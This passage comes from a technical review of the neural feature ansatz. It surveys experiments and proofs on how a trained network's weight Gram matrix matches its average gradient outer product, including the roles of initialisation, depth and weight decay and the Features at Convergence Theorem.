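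They repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs, with a network trained to detect glasses. They compared only the diagonals, using Pearson correlation, which fell from 0.91 to 0.04 when they replaced K's eigenvectors with random ones. The 0.04 can't be compared with the earlier 0.53, which used a different measure, but it rules out the possibility that this layer responded to a single direction. If it had, the random K would have given nearly the same diagonal as the real one.

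### Fully connected networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements. They trained a network on each of 121 tabular classification tasks, in which each example is a row of numbers, such as a patient's test results. Every network had five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and trained for 500 epochs by gradient descent on small batches. With s = 1, the median Pearson correlation between the trained NFM and the AGOP was above 0.85.

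Two choices in this experiment favoured a high score. The first layer's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001, much smaller than usual. The experimenters also subtracted each layer's initial weights from its final weights before computing the trained NFM. This makes little difference in the first layer, where the initial weights were almost zero, but in the deeper layers it removes the near-identity contribution of the random initial weights. The score is then based on how training changed the weights, which is sensible to measure for a theory of learning, but the ansatz uses WᵀW computed from the final weights.

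As a control, they correlated the trained NFM with the initial one and found consistently lower correlations. This confirms that training gave the matrices new structure. But this control is a weak test of the ansatz, because it does not show how well the AGOP would have matched the NFM if K had been unrelated to W.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained narrower networks, with five hidden layers of 64 units, on five CelebA labels and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. These are the Pearson correlations for each layer, again with the initial weights subtracted:

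| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | 5 o'clock shadow | Necktie | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The first-layer matrices have 27,648 rows and columns, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and they match very closely. The leading eigenvectors of the two matrices look the same when drawn as images, and they highlight the part of the face that the label refers to. The match is weaker and less regular in deeper layers. The glasses network drops to 0.69 in the third layer and returns to 0.99 in the fifth, while the SVHN network declines steadily to 0.60. The preprint illustrates the deeper layers with the rosy-cheeks network, whose fit is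 neither the best nor the worst of the six.

The correlation between initial and trained NFMs was at most 0.01 in the first layers of these networks and between 0.14 and 0.43 in the others. Even the lowest correlation in the table, 0.60, is higher than all of these. But the third layer of the glasses network fits the predicted proportionality less closely than the first layer does.

The choice of nonlinearity does not seem to be critical. On the 121 tabular tasks, networks of width 64 with sigmoid, sine, hyperbolic tangent or leaky ReLU units all had median correlations above 0.65 in every layer. These networks used the default starting weights of the PyTorch software library and the optimiser Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The width, starting weights and optimiser all changed along with the nonlinearity, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.65 is hard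 to attribute to any one of them.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The experiments on fully connected networks don't show whether the ansatz also holds under less favourable conditions. Beaglehole and colleagues tested it on downloaded networks that other people had trained for other purposes, namely AlexNet and all the VGG networks and ResNets available in PyTorch. These are well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their training involved many complications that the theory leaves out, including normalisation of each layer's activity, connections that skip layers, and artificially altered copies of the images.

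The Pearson correlation between NFM and patch AGOP was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in most of the layers tested overall. The ResNets have many more layers, so the measurements covered only the first layer of each block, which still meant 50 blocks in the deepest one. Correlations were lower in randomly initialised ResNets than in trained ones, which shows that training produces at least part of the match. I think these networks are the best evidence for the ansatz, because nobody had chosen their starting weights or training schedule with the AGOP in mind.

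The two matrices also act on images in the same way. Beaglehole and colleagues multiplied every patch of a photograph by the square root of the NFM and replaced the pixel at the patch's centre with the length of the result, then did the same with the AGOP. In VGG11, both versions brightened objects and their edges. Earlier work had already found that early layers of these networks detect edges, and the match suggests that edges are also where small changes to a patch most affect the classification.

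They also trained SimpleNet, a plain convolutional network, on five datasets of small images and again found consistently high correlations. Its test accuracy ranged from 51.5 per cent on a shrunken version of ImageNet to 97 per cent on German traffic signs, so a high correlation does not require near-perfect accuracy. Finally, they trained shallow networks on ten datasets while varying the architecture. Larger patches lowered the score slightly. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the layer's output, raised it compared with average pooling or no pooling. They used the cosine for this last comparison, so its values are not directly comparable with the Pearson correlations for the ImageNet networks.

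*Feature learning as alignment* says that earlier work, including the *Science* paper, found high correlations in all layers, even in GPT-family language models and in vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. It also tests a small GPT with three attention layers, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare, and reports separate scores for the query, key and value matrices. This network is far smaller than current language models, so its scores are a poor guide to theirs.

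### Starting weights, width, depth and optimiser

If the ansatz describes feature learning, the score should be high in the rich regime of training and low in the lazy one. The simplest way to move between the two is to change the size of the starting weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on the 121 tabular tasks, varying the standard deviation of the initial first-layer weights from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁸. Smaller starting weights gave higher correlations.

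The reason is partly arithmetic. Let W₀ be the initial weights and W − W₀ the change during training. Then WᵀW contains the term W₀ᵀW₀, which is random and has nothing to do with the task, and WᵀKW contains W₀ᵀKW₀. If the weights move far from a small start, both terms become negligible. *Feature learning as alignment* therefore introduces a centred score, the cosine between

(W − W₀)ᵀ(W − W₀) and (W − W₀)ᵀK(W − W₀),

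in which the initial weights appear only through K. Its experiments cover fully connected networks with five hidden layers on six image datasets, VGG-11 on small colour photographs, and the Shakespeare GPT, all with starting weights of ordinary or large size. The centred score was consistently higher than the plain one, above all early in training and in the deeper layers. In most settings the plain score caught up by the end, as the changes came to outweigh the initial weights.

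In the task with five products, large starting weights kept the plain score from rising. After ordinary training, the NFM still resembled the identity matrix, and the AGOP showed the relevant inputs only faintly. A network can therefore fit its training data without satisfying the ansatz, as expected of lazy training.

Narrower networks also had higher correlations when Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared five widths from 64 to 1,024 on the tabular tasks, using default starting weights and Adam. Wide networks with conventional starting weights are closer to the lazy regime, so each weight moves less. Subtracting the initial weights from the NFM does not fully correct for this, because the initial weights still contribute to the AGOP.

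The clearest figures on depth come from Tansley and colleagues, who studied linear layers and used the exponent 1/L throughout. Their targets depended on 2, 5 or 20 directions among 20 inputs, and they trained each network for about 60,000 epochs with several optimisers and strengths of weight decay. The final cosine was at least 0.98 in every run with two linear layers, but ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 with five. The lowest values came from runs that combined a target depending on all 20 directions, weak weight decay, and small-batch gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. These values are below the untrained five-layer network's cosine of 0.915, so training seems to have made the match worse in those runs.

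Stronger weight decay usually improved the alignment. With five linear layers, a target with five relevant directions and no noise in the labels, Adam reached 0.95 at a weight decay of 0.00001 and 1.00 at 0.001. Plain gradient descent on small batches reached 0.97 and 0.98 at those two settings, and 1.00 only at 0.01. In the noisy 20-direction case, raising weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01 increased the momentum method's score from 0.83 to 0.93. Deeper networks took longer to align, and momentum sped this up. Tansley and colleagues saw similar behaviour on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where Adam aligned the matrices faster than gradient descent with momentum.

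They also trained ordinary ReLU networks of two to five layers on the target with five relevant directions, and examined the singular values of the first layer instead of a similarity score. The weights recovered the target's low-dimensional structure at every depth, and more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. The ansatz predicts this when the network has learned the target well, because the AGOP then has only five large eigenvalues, but the experiment doesn't test the exponent in the ansatz.

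An optimiser can also be designed to raise the score. *Feature learning as alignment* proposes Speed Limited Optimization, which divides each layer's gradient by its length, so that the layer moves a preset distance at every step even when the loss is nearly flat. With a high speed for the first layer and low speeds for the rest, both the plain and the centred score came close to 1 in the five-product task, whatever the size of the starting weights. The first-layer NFM also came to resemble the EGOP of the target. In a network with three hidden layers and a similar target, the layer with the lowest score was given the highest speed at each step. All the layers finished with the same score, which was higher than any layer had reached under ordinary gradient descent, and the error on new data was also lower.

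## Why training aligns weights with gradients

In the five-product network of the last section, scrambling the eigenvectors of K lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.53. Training must therefore have aligned the weights and K with each other. The explanation starts with the rule that updates the weights.

### One example, then one step

Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), where W is the first layer's weight matrix and g is everything that comes after it. Suppose there is a single training example (x, y), the loss is ½(y − f(x))², and gradient descent changes only W, starting from W = 0. By the chain rule, each step adds

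η (y − f(x)) ∇g(Wx) xᵀ

to W, where η is the step size. This is a column times the row xᵀ, so W always has the form axᵀ for some column a. The NFM is then ‖a‖²xxᵀ. The gradient of f at any point v is Wᵀ∇g(Wv) = (aᵀ∇g(Wv))x, which is a multiple of x, so its outer product is also a multiple of xxᵀ. This is Proposition 1 of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, and it holds for any differentiable g and any number of steps. If ∇g(0) = 0, W never moves and the result is empty.

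Starting the weights at zero matters because random initial weights would add an unrelated term to the NFM. If the first layer is random and never trains, the NFM has the highest rank the layer's shape allows, while the gradient outer product at a single point has rank one.

With many examples, the argument survives for one step. When W = 0, every example reaches g as the same vector, zero, and so has the same gradient ∇g(0). If also g(0) = 0, the first step gives

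W = η ∇g(0) mᵀ, with m = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Both matrices are now multiples of mmᵀ, where m is the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. From the second step on, ∇g(Wxᵢ) differs between examples and W is no longer a single column times a single row, so the proof applies only to the first step.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also treat two-layer linear networks with one output, an infinitely wide hidden layer and a first layer that starts at zero. They prove that the two matrices are equal after any number of steps if the second layer is fixed, and after two steps if both layers are trained. Here too W keeps the form of one column times one row, so the layer responds to a single input direction. As the last section showed, such a layer satisfies the ansatz whatever K is, so these results, though correct, cover only the case in which K doesn't matter.

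### Random outer layers

Theorem 1, the main theorem of the 2022 paper, applies to deep ReLU networks with standard Gaussian inputs, any first layer, and later layers whose weights are random, independent and mean zero. As the widths of those later layers go to infinity, the AGOP, averaged over the random output weights, equals the first layer's NFM up to a factor that depends on the first layer's width.

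In a network with one hidden layer, let wⱼ be the weights of neuron j and aⱼ its output weight. The gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the neurons that are active at x, so its outer product contains a term aᵢaⱼwᵢwⱼᵀ for every pair of active neurons. The average of aᵢaⱼ over the random output weights is zero unless i = j, which leaves the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over the active neurons. Each neuron is active for half of all Gaussian inputs, so the average over inputs is ½WᵀW, and the normalisation in the theorem removes the ½. For deeper networks, the proof repeats this cancellation layer by layer. It relies on the "gradient independence ansatz", a common simplification in the theory of wide networks that lets one replace each weight matrix in the gradient with a fresh random copy.

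This argument doesn't use the labels or the loss. Averaging over the outer layers turns K into a multiple of the identity, so the theorem holds whether the first layer is trained or randomly initialized, and therefore can't explain learning. It also doesn't describe a trained network, because the outer weights of a trained network have adapted to the first layer. In the five-product network, K was very far from the identity.

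The theorem doesn't describe a single untrained network very well. With one fixed set of output weights, the terms for different neurons do not cancel. The average gradient is about ½Σⱼaⱼwⱼ, and the outer product of this vector with itself gives the AGOP one large eigenvalue that has no counterpart in the NFM. Only averaging over many networks removes this eigenvalue. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose using the theorem for training one layer at a time, fixing each layer before training the next, but ordinary training changes all the layers together.

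### The same gradients in both places

*Gradient descent induces alignment between weights and the empirical NTK* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) studies the case that the 2022 results leave out, in which K is both nontrivial and relevant. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Feature learning as alignment*.

Their explanation rests on a simple fact about the chain rule. Let pᵢ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to z = Wx at example i, so that K is the average of pᵢpᵢᵀ. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and with squared error, the weights change at the rate

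dW/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ pᵢ xᵢᵀ,

where rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the residual, the error still to be corrected. The vectors pᵢ that make up K are also the columns from which training assembles the change in W. If the pᵢ have a large component in some direction, K is large there, and the weight change tends to be large there too, unless the contributions of different examples cancel.

This suggests that the weights turn toward K. But K also changes during training, so it could be turning toward the weights instead. To check, Beaglehole and colleagues computed a version of K from the changes in the pᵢ alone and compared it with the NFM of the initial weights. The correlation fell during training, so K turning toward the initial weights does not drive the alignment. They also measured how much the changes in K contribute to the agreement between the changes in the weights and K. The contribution was small early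 in training and when the initial weights were large, but it mattered later.

They therefore focused on the centred correlation from the last section. If the weights are W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is their initial value and Δ is the change, this correlation is the cosine between ΔᵀΔ and ΔᵀKΔ.

### The first moments of training

To see what the centred correlation is at the start, put the pᵢ into the rows of a matrix P with n rows, one for each example. Then K = PᵀP/n. The product in the other order,

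Γ = PPᵀ,

is an n-by-n matrix whose entry Γᵢⱼ = pᵢ·pⱼ measures how similar the gradients are at examples i and j. K compares pairs of neurons, and Γ compares pairs of examples. Beaglehole and colleagues call Γ the pre-activation tangent kernel. Multiplying Γᵢⱼ by xᵢ·xⱼ gives the layer's share of the neural tangent kernel (the "NTK" of their title), the kernel that governs lazy training.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and R the diagonal matrix of residuals. The rate of change of the weights is then PᵀRX, so after a short time t the change is Δ ≈ tPᵀRX. Substituting this into the two centred matrices gives

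ΔᵀΔ ≈ t² XᵀR Γ RX,

ΔᵀKΔ ≈ (t²/n) XᵀR Γ² RX.

Both matrices and their first time derivatives are zero at the start. Their second derivatives are nonzero and equal 2XᵀRΓRX and (2/n)XᵀRΓ²RX. The inputs X and residuals R appear in the same places in both expressions, which differ only by a factor of 1/n and one extra power of Γ. The labels do not appear in the ansatz, but training brings them into both sides in the same way, through the residuals.

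If Γ is a multiple of a projection (a matrix that keeps some directions unchanged and removes the rest), then Γ² is proportional to Γ and the centred correlation starts at exactly 1. Otherwise, Γ and Γ² have the same eigenvectors, and Beaglehole and colleagues expect a high correlation for a range of eigenvalues, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, if RX is the identity and Γ has one eigenvalue of 10 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1, the cosine between Γ and Γ² is 0.57, because the large eigenvalue contributes most of the squared norm of Γ² but little of the squared norm of Γ.

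### Data on a sphere

Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation does reach 1 in one well-studied setting. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and the network has one hidden layer. The theorem requires the following:

- The target f* has a linear component, meaning that the average of f*(x)x does not shrink to zero as d grows. Its values also stay below a fixed power of log d, except with very small probability.
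- The number of examples grows faster than d times a power of log d but more slowly than d²; with a thousand inputs, this means very roughly between a thousand and a million examples.
- The hidden layer is infinitely wide.
- The loss is squared error and the network's initial output is zero, either because its initial weights are tiny or because one subtracts an untrained copy of the network.
- Γᵢⱼ is a smooth function of the angle between the two inputs, with positive value, slope and curvature where they are perpendicular.

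As n and d go to infinity, the cosine between the two second derivatives at time zero tends to 1. The theorem permits scalings of the weights under which wide networks learn features, so training doesn't have to be lazy here, though it often is at infinite width.

In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere are almost perpendicular. The similarity Γᵢⱼ is therefore close to the same constant γ for every pair of different examples, and the kernel is approximately

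Γ ≈ γ 11ᵀ + (α/d) XXᵀ + μI,

where 1 is the column of n ones and α and μ are constants that depend on the nonlinearity. The matrix 11ᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, n, which makes it a multiple of a projection. Its contribution to Γ is larger than that of XXᵀ by a factor of about d. Keeping only this part, and using the fact that the residuals equal the labels at the start, one finds

XᵀR 11ᵀ RX = (Xᵀy)(Xᵀy)ᵀ = mmᵀ,

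where m = Σᵢyᵢxᵢ is the same vector as before. The extra power of Γ only multiplies this by a constant.

The gradients pᵢ share a large component because a neuron's average slope is not zero. To a first approximation, every example therefore updates W along the same column vector, and the row vectors add up to the label-weighted sum of the inputs. Dividing this sum by n gives the label-weighted mean. For a linear target β·x, this mean points along β, the only direction that affects the target.

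Unlike the 2022 propositions, the theorem allows a first layer with nonzero initial weights, but it covers only the very start of training. The agreement again comes from a single direction: Δ is close to one column times one row, so almost any K would give a centred correlation near 1. The theorem also does not help determine the exponent s, because a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue is proportional to all of its positive powers.

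The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, which most of the experiments use. For ReLU, the similarity between two gradients has infinite slope where the two inputs coincide.

### Targets without a linear component

For Gaussian inputs, the label-weighted mean is the simple average derivative estimator, and it has the weakness described in the section on statistics. It tends to zero for y = x₁x₂, because reversing the sign of every input leaves the label unchanged. It also tends to zero for the five-product target, which Beaglehole and colleagues used in most of their synthetic experiments and which their theorem does not cover.

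In a finite sample, m is not exactly zero, but its direction is noise. The size of mmᵀ is about nd, while the XXᵀ part of Γ contributes a useful term of about n²/d. The noise from mmᵀ is larger unless n is of order d² or more. A wide network whose neurons have a nonzero average slope could therefore begin training with a high centred correlation along a direction that is useless for prediction.

Other networks do better from the start. Beaglehole and colleagues analyse one that squares its hidden values, f(x) = Σⱼaⱼ(wⱼ·x)². The slope of the square averages zero over random weights, so the constant part of Γ vanishes, and at infinite width Γ is proportional to XXᵀ. With Y for the diagonal matrix of labels, the second derivatives of the two centred matrices are then proportional to

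(XᵀYX)² and XᵀYX · XᵀX · XᵀYX.

If the inputs are equally spread in all directions and n is much larger than d, XᵀX is close to n times the identity, and the two expressions are proportional. Here the agreement can extend over several directions. For y = x₁x₂ with Gaussian inputs, XᵀYX/n tends to a matrix with 1 in the two off-diagonal positions for x₁ and x₂ and zeros elsewhere. This limit is the target's average matrix of second derivatives, which Li's principal Hessian directions use. Its square is the identity on the first two coordinates and zero on the rest, which is the EGOP of the target. The first change in the weights therefore already amplifies the plane of x₁ and x₂, on which the target depends.

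The extra factor XᵀX can also make the alignment fail. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, XᵀX distorts the second expression but not the first. Beaglehole and colleagues used this to build a dataset that breaks early alignment. They also calculated the early correlation for the squaring network when the number of examples, the number of inputs and the width all grow in proportion. They used random matrix theory and assumed that the relevant sums are close to their averages over random initial weights, and that those weights are unrelated to the data in a suitable sense. With all three numbers equal to 1,024, the predictions closely matched the measured correlations.

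For networks with two hidden layers, they replaced Γ by its average over initial weights. They used Gaussian inputs with randomly oriented axes and variance 1/(1 + jᵅ) along the jth axis. The exponent α is unrelated to the constant in Γ. When α is near zero or very large, the input covariance is nearly a multiple of a projection. The measured correlation was lower at intermediate values of α, as the approximation predicts. The approximation worked less well for ReLU than for the square activation because it leaves out part of the ReLU's slope.

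### Measured correlations during training

If the early-time account is right, the centred correlation should be high almost from the start of training and depend little on the scale of the initial weights. The plain correlation should rise later, as Δ outgrows W₀. Beaglehole and colleagues plotted both correlations over the course of training.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and learned the five-product target from 256 examples with 32 inputs each. They varied only the scale of the first layer's initial weights. The centred correlation stayed high throughout training at every scale, and early on it was especially high and hardly depended on the scale. But the final plain correlation could depend strongly on the scale, most visibly in the second layer. The pattern was similar when some directions of the input had much larger variance than others.

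In the larger networks of the last section, the centred score was also high early on, and the plain score usually caught up later. The fully connected networks trained for 50 or 150 epochs on up to 50,000 images per dataset, VGG-11 trained for 50 epochs without batch normalisation, and the Shakespeare GPT trained without weight decay or dropout.

The timing agrees with the theory, even though these networks are deeper than the ones in the proofs and the GPT was trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The GPT result also shows that the correlation can develop without weight decay. The measurements don't show how much of the early agreement comes from a single shared direction, which would be enough to produce a centred score close to 1. The test with scrambled eigenvectors could distinguish this from broader agreement, but Beaglehole and colleagues applied it to the plain score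 of trained networks.

A high centred correlation raises the plain correlation only if the weights change enough. Beaglehole and colleagues measured how much of the overlap between NFM and AGOP comes from the weight change Δ alone, and found that this centred share grew as the initial weights shrank. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, shrinking the initial weights has the same effect as enlarging the labels, so the weights must move further to fit them. They also designed an optimiser that increases the centred share without smaller initial weights.

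### Later training

The derivation above fixes K at its initial value. As the later layers learn, the pᵢ change, so predicting the correlation at later times would require tracking them. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest approximating the network by a quadratic function of its weights, or using the fact that some directions of the loss surface change slowly, but they do not carry out either approach.

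The change in K during training can be large enough to alter the exponent s. In a two-layer linear network with several outputs, a wide hidden layer and small random initial weights, W₂W₂ᵀ starts close to a multiple of the identity. ΔᵀΔ and ΔᵀKΔ are then proportional, which corresponds to s = 1. By the end of training the layers are nearly balanced, and the NFM is close to the square root of the AGOP, so s = ½. The exponent changes because K = W₂ᵀW₂ has grown along with the first layer, so an argument that holds K fixed can't explain the change.

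Linear networks are the only case in which theory covers all of training. Gradient flow keeps the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant, so layers that start balanced remain balanced. Tansley and colleagues show that, for two such layers, the exponent of ½ therefore holds throughout training. With ReLU or another nonlinearity, the matrix difference may not stay constant. If the network has no bias terms and its nonlinearity scales with its input, as ReLU does, gradient flow still preserves a weaker quantity, which is the difference between the squared lengths of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors.

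Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, asks for less than the ansatz does, namely that the NFM and the AGOP have the same eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. Two symmetric matrices A and B have a common set of eigenvectors exactly when their commutator, [A, B] = AB − BA, is zero. Writing out the products gives

[AGOP, NFM] = Wᵀ[K, WWᵀ]W.

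If K and WWᵀ share eigenvectors, so do the AGOP and the NFM. The converse can fail, because the outer factors of W shrink any disagreement in directions where W is small and erase it where W is zero. Experiments that compare the AGOP with the NFM may therefore make K and the weights look better aligned than they are.

Nyström shows that gradient flow alone does not force either commutator to shrink. Proving that one shrinks requires a further assumption, such as a bound that ties the misalignment to how fast the loss falls, or damping that acts directly on the misalignment. Nyström also constructs solvable examples in which misalignment temporarily grows while gradient flow lowers the loss. One source of misalignment is the mismatch between WWᵀ and the pattern of slopes that the nonlinearity produces at each input. In numerical experiments on small regression problems, the loss fell by a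 factor of about a thousand without a corresponding fall in this mismatch.

That mismatch is one of four terms into which Nyström divides [K, WWᵀ]. The others are misalignment passed back from later layers, the imbalance between adjacent weight matrices, and the variation of the gradients from one input to another. In the middle layers of the deeper networks, the imbalance and the misalignment passed back from later layers were large but mostly cancelled each other at every depth and width tested. Rescaling two adjacent layers in opposite ways, which leaves the network's initial function unchanged, changed the sizes of the terms. A small commutator in a trained network can therefore come from cancellation rather than from each source of misalignment shrinking. No theorem yet explains why the terms cancel.

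In *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) study the training dynamics through the hidden representations. They derive an equation in which the NFM links each weight update to a corresponding "virtual" movement of the features. This gives the NFM a role throughout training, but a proof of the ansatz would still have to show that the AGOP changes along with it. Other work avoids having to follow K by starting from the conditions that hold at convergence.

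## What holds when training has converged

Gradient descent with weight decay converges to a point where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel for every weight. In linear networks, this condition makes the ansatz exact, with an exponent that depends on depth. In other networks, it gives an exact formula for the NFM, but the ansatz follows from that formula only under further conditions.

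### Linear networks of any depth

Take a network of four linear layers, f(x) = W₄W₃W₂W₁x. Its Jacobian is the same product of matrices at every input. Suppose that adjacent layers are balanced, so that W₄ᵀW₄ = W₃W₃ᵀ, W₃ᵀW₃ = W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Substituting these one after another, from the middle of the AGOP outward, gives

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₃ᵀ(W₄ᵀW₄)W₃W₂W₁

= W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)²W₂W₁

= W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)³W₁

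= (W₁ᵀW₁)⁴.

Each substitution removes one layer and raises the power by one. With L layers, the AGOP is the Lth power of the first layer's NFM, so the ansatz holds with s = 1/L.

*Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) proved this for every layer of linear networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements of it. The AGOP of layer ℓ depends only on layers ℓ and above, so its exponent is 1/(L − ℓ + 1), which rises from 1/L in the first layer to 1 in the last. Tansley and colleagues later proved the first-layer case for ordinary vector inputs and added a result for layers that start unbalanced.

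The exponent is meaningful only if the network has several outputs. With one output, the last weight matrix is a single row, and balance forces every other layer to have only one nonzero singular value, as Tansley and colleagues point out. Each layer then responds to a single input direction, so any exponent fits.

The same substitutions explain the exponent. For the first layer, K = PᵀP, where P is the product of the later layers. In a balanced network this equals (W₁W₁ᵀ)^(L−1), which is the form the ansatz requires, (WWᵀ)^(1/s − 1), with s = 1/L. Each later layer that has taken on the first layer's singular values contributes one factor of W₁W₁ᵀ to K, so the exponent falls from 1, when K is a multiple of the identity, to ½ with one such layer, ⅓ with two, and so on. For example, if each of three layers is diag(2, 1), then K is diag(16, 1), the AGOP is diag(64, 1), and the NFM is diag(4,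 1), the cube root of the AGOP.

### How weight decay balances the layers

Let A and B be the weight matrices of two adjacent linear layers, with B applied after A, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA. Under gradient flow with weight decay λ,

dA/dt = −BᵀG − λA and dB/dt = −GAᵀ − λB.

Now differentiate BᵀB and AAᵀ. Both derivatives contain the same terms in G, −BᵀGAᵀ − AGᵀB, which cancel in the difference D = BᵀB − AAᵀ. Only the weight decay is left:

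dD/dt = −2λD, so D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0).

Without weight decay, D stays at its starting value. With weight decay, any imbalance shrinks exponentially, whatever the loss. Tansley and colleagues use this result, which comes from earlier work on attention layers, to bound the distance between the NFM and the Lth root of the AGOP. The bound shrinks like e^(−2λt/L), so it shrinks more slowly for deeper networks, which is consistent with their experiments.

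The formula also shows roughly how long balancing takes. Time t is roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The plain small-batch runs took 60,000 passes of 32 steps each, with a step size of 0.0001, so t was about 192. By the end, about 2 per cent of the initial imbalance should remain at λ = 0.01, 68 per cent at λ = 0.001, and more than 99 per cent at λ = 0.00001. This agrees with the results in the section on measurements, where plain small-batch gradient descent brought five linear layers to a score of 1.00 only at the strongest weight decay.

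Weight decay can also be too strong. When Tansley and colleagues built the target from Gaussian functions instead of ReLUs, λ = 0.01 drove the weights toward zero and the networks did not learn the target. Gradient descent with finite step sizes keeps linear layers only approximately balanced. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that this adds an error to the ansatz proportional to the remaining imbalance.

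### An exact formula for the feature matrix

A nonlinearity between two layers breaks the cancellation, so weight decay need not balance them. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, the later version of *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, therefore work with one layer at a time. Let hᵢ be the layer's input for example i, and let qᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output, Whᵢ. At a critical point, the gradient of the regularised loss with respect to W is zero:

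(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢhᵢᵀ + λW = 0.

Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀqᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT), and the matrix on the right is also called FACT. The formula has no exponent or unknown constant. It holds in any architecture, for any weight matrix that affects the model only by multiplying an internal vector.

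For a direction v of length one, the formula reads

‖Wv‖² = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (v·∇ₕℓᵢ)(v·hᵢ).

Each product on the right is the rate at which the loss changes as hᵢ stretches along v. A converged layer therefore amplifies a direction in proportion to how fast stretching the inputs further along it would reduce the loss.

We can check this on the small network with W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1). Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, λ = 0.1, and the target is (4.1x₁, 1.1x₂). The network computes (4x₁, x₂) and is at a critical point of half the squared error plus the penalty. Weight decay keeps it from fitting the target exactly, leaving a residual of (0.1x₁, 0.1x₂). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(0.4x₁, 0.1x₂). Multiplying by the input and averaging gives −diag(0.4, 0.1), and dividing by −λ gives diag(4, 1), which is the first layer's NFM.

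If λ goes to zero, so does the residual, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. FACT therefore gives no prediction for networks trained without weight decay, such as the Shakespeare GPT in the last section, whose weights still aligned with K. Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that one might recover the limit from the network's tangent kernel, but leave this open.

### FACT and the AGOP on image data

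Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used squared error and treated training as converged when the loss on a batch fell to 0.001. Away from a critical point FACT need not be symmetric, so they also computed a symmetric version, the square root of FACT·FACTᵀ. These are the Pearson correlations with the first layer's NFM:

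| Training data | Weight decay | FACT | Symmetric FACT | Square root of AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 |
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.923 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 |

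FACT holds exactly at a critical point, so a score below 1 means that the network had not quite reached that point. On CIFAR-10 the networks were evidently still some way off. Incomplete convergence can't explain the AGOP's lower scores on MNIST, though, because with all 60,000 images FACT reached 0.999 and the AGOP only 0.909. The ansatz is therefore only a good approximation on MNIST.

The AGOP may have done worse than it could have because of the choice of exponent. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used s = ½, following earlier work, and report that s = 1 did worse. If the best exponent falls with depth in ReLU networks as it does in linear ones, ½ is too large for a deep network. The depth of their ReLU networks is unclear, because the paper describes them in different places as having five layers, five hidden layers and a depth of 3. They also trained linear networks of two to seven layers,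 in which the AGOP to the power 1/L had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the NFM, and FACT scored at least 0.999 at every depth.

During most of training the comparison comes out the other way. On CIFAR-10, FACT correlated poorly with the NFM for most epochs and then rose sharply near the end. The reason is visible in the equation for gradient flow. If W is still changing, then

FACT = WᵀW + (1/λ) Wᵀ(dW/dt).

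With λ = 0.0001, the formula multiplies any remaining change in the weights by 10,000, so FACT matches the NFM only once the weights have almost stopped changing. The centred correlations in the last section showed that the AGOP carries information about the weights much earlier.

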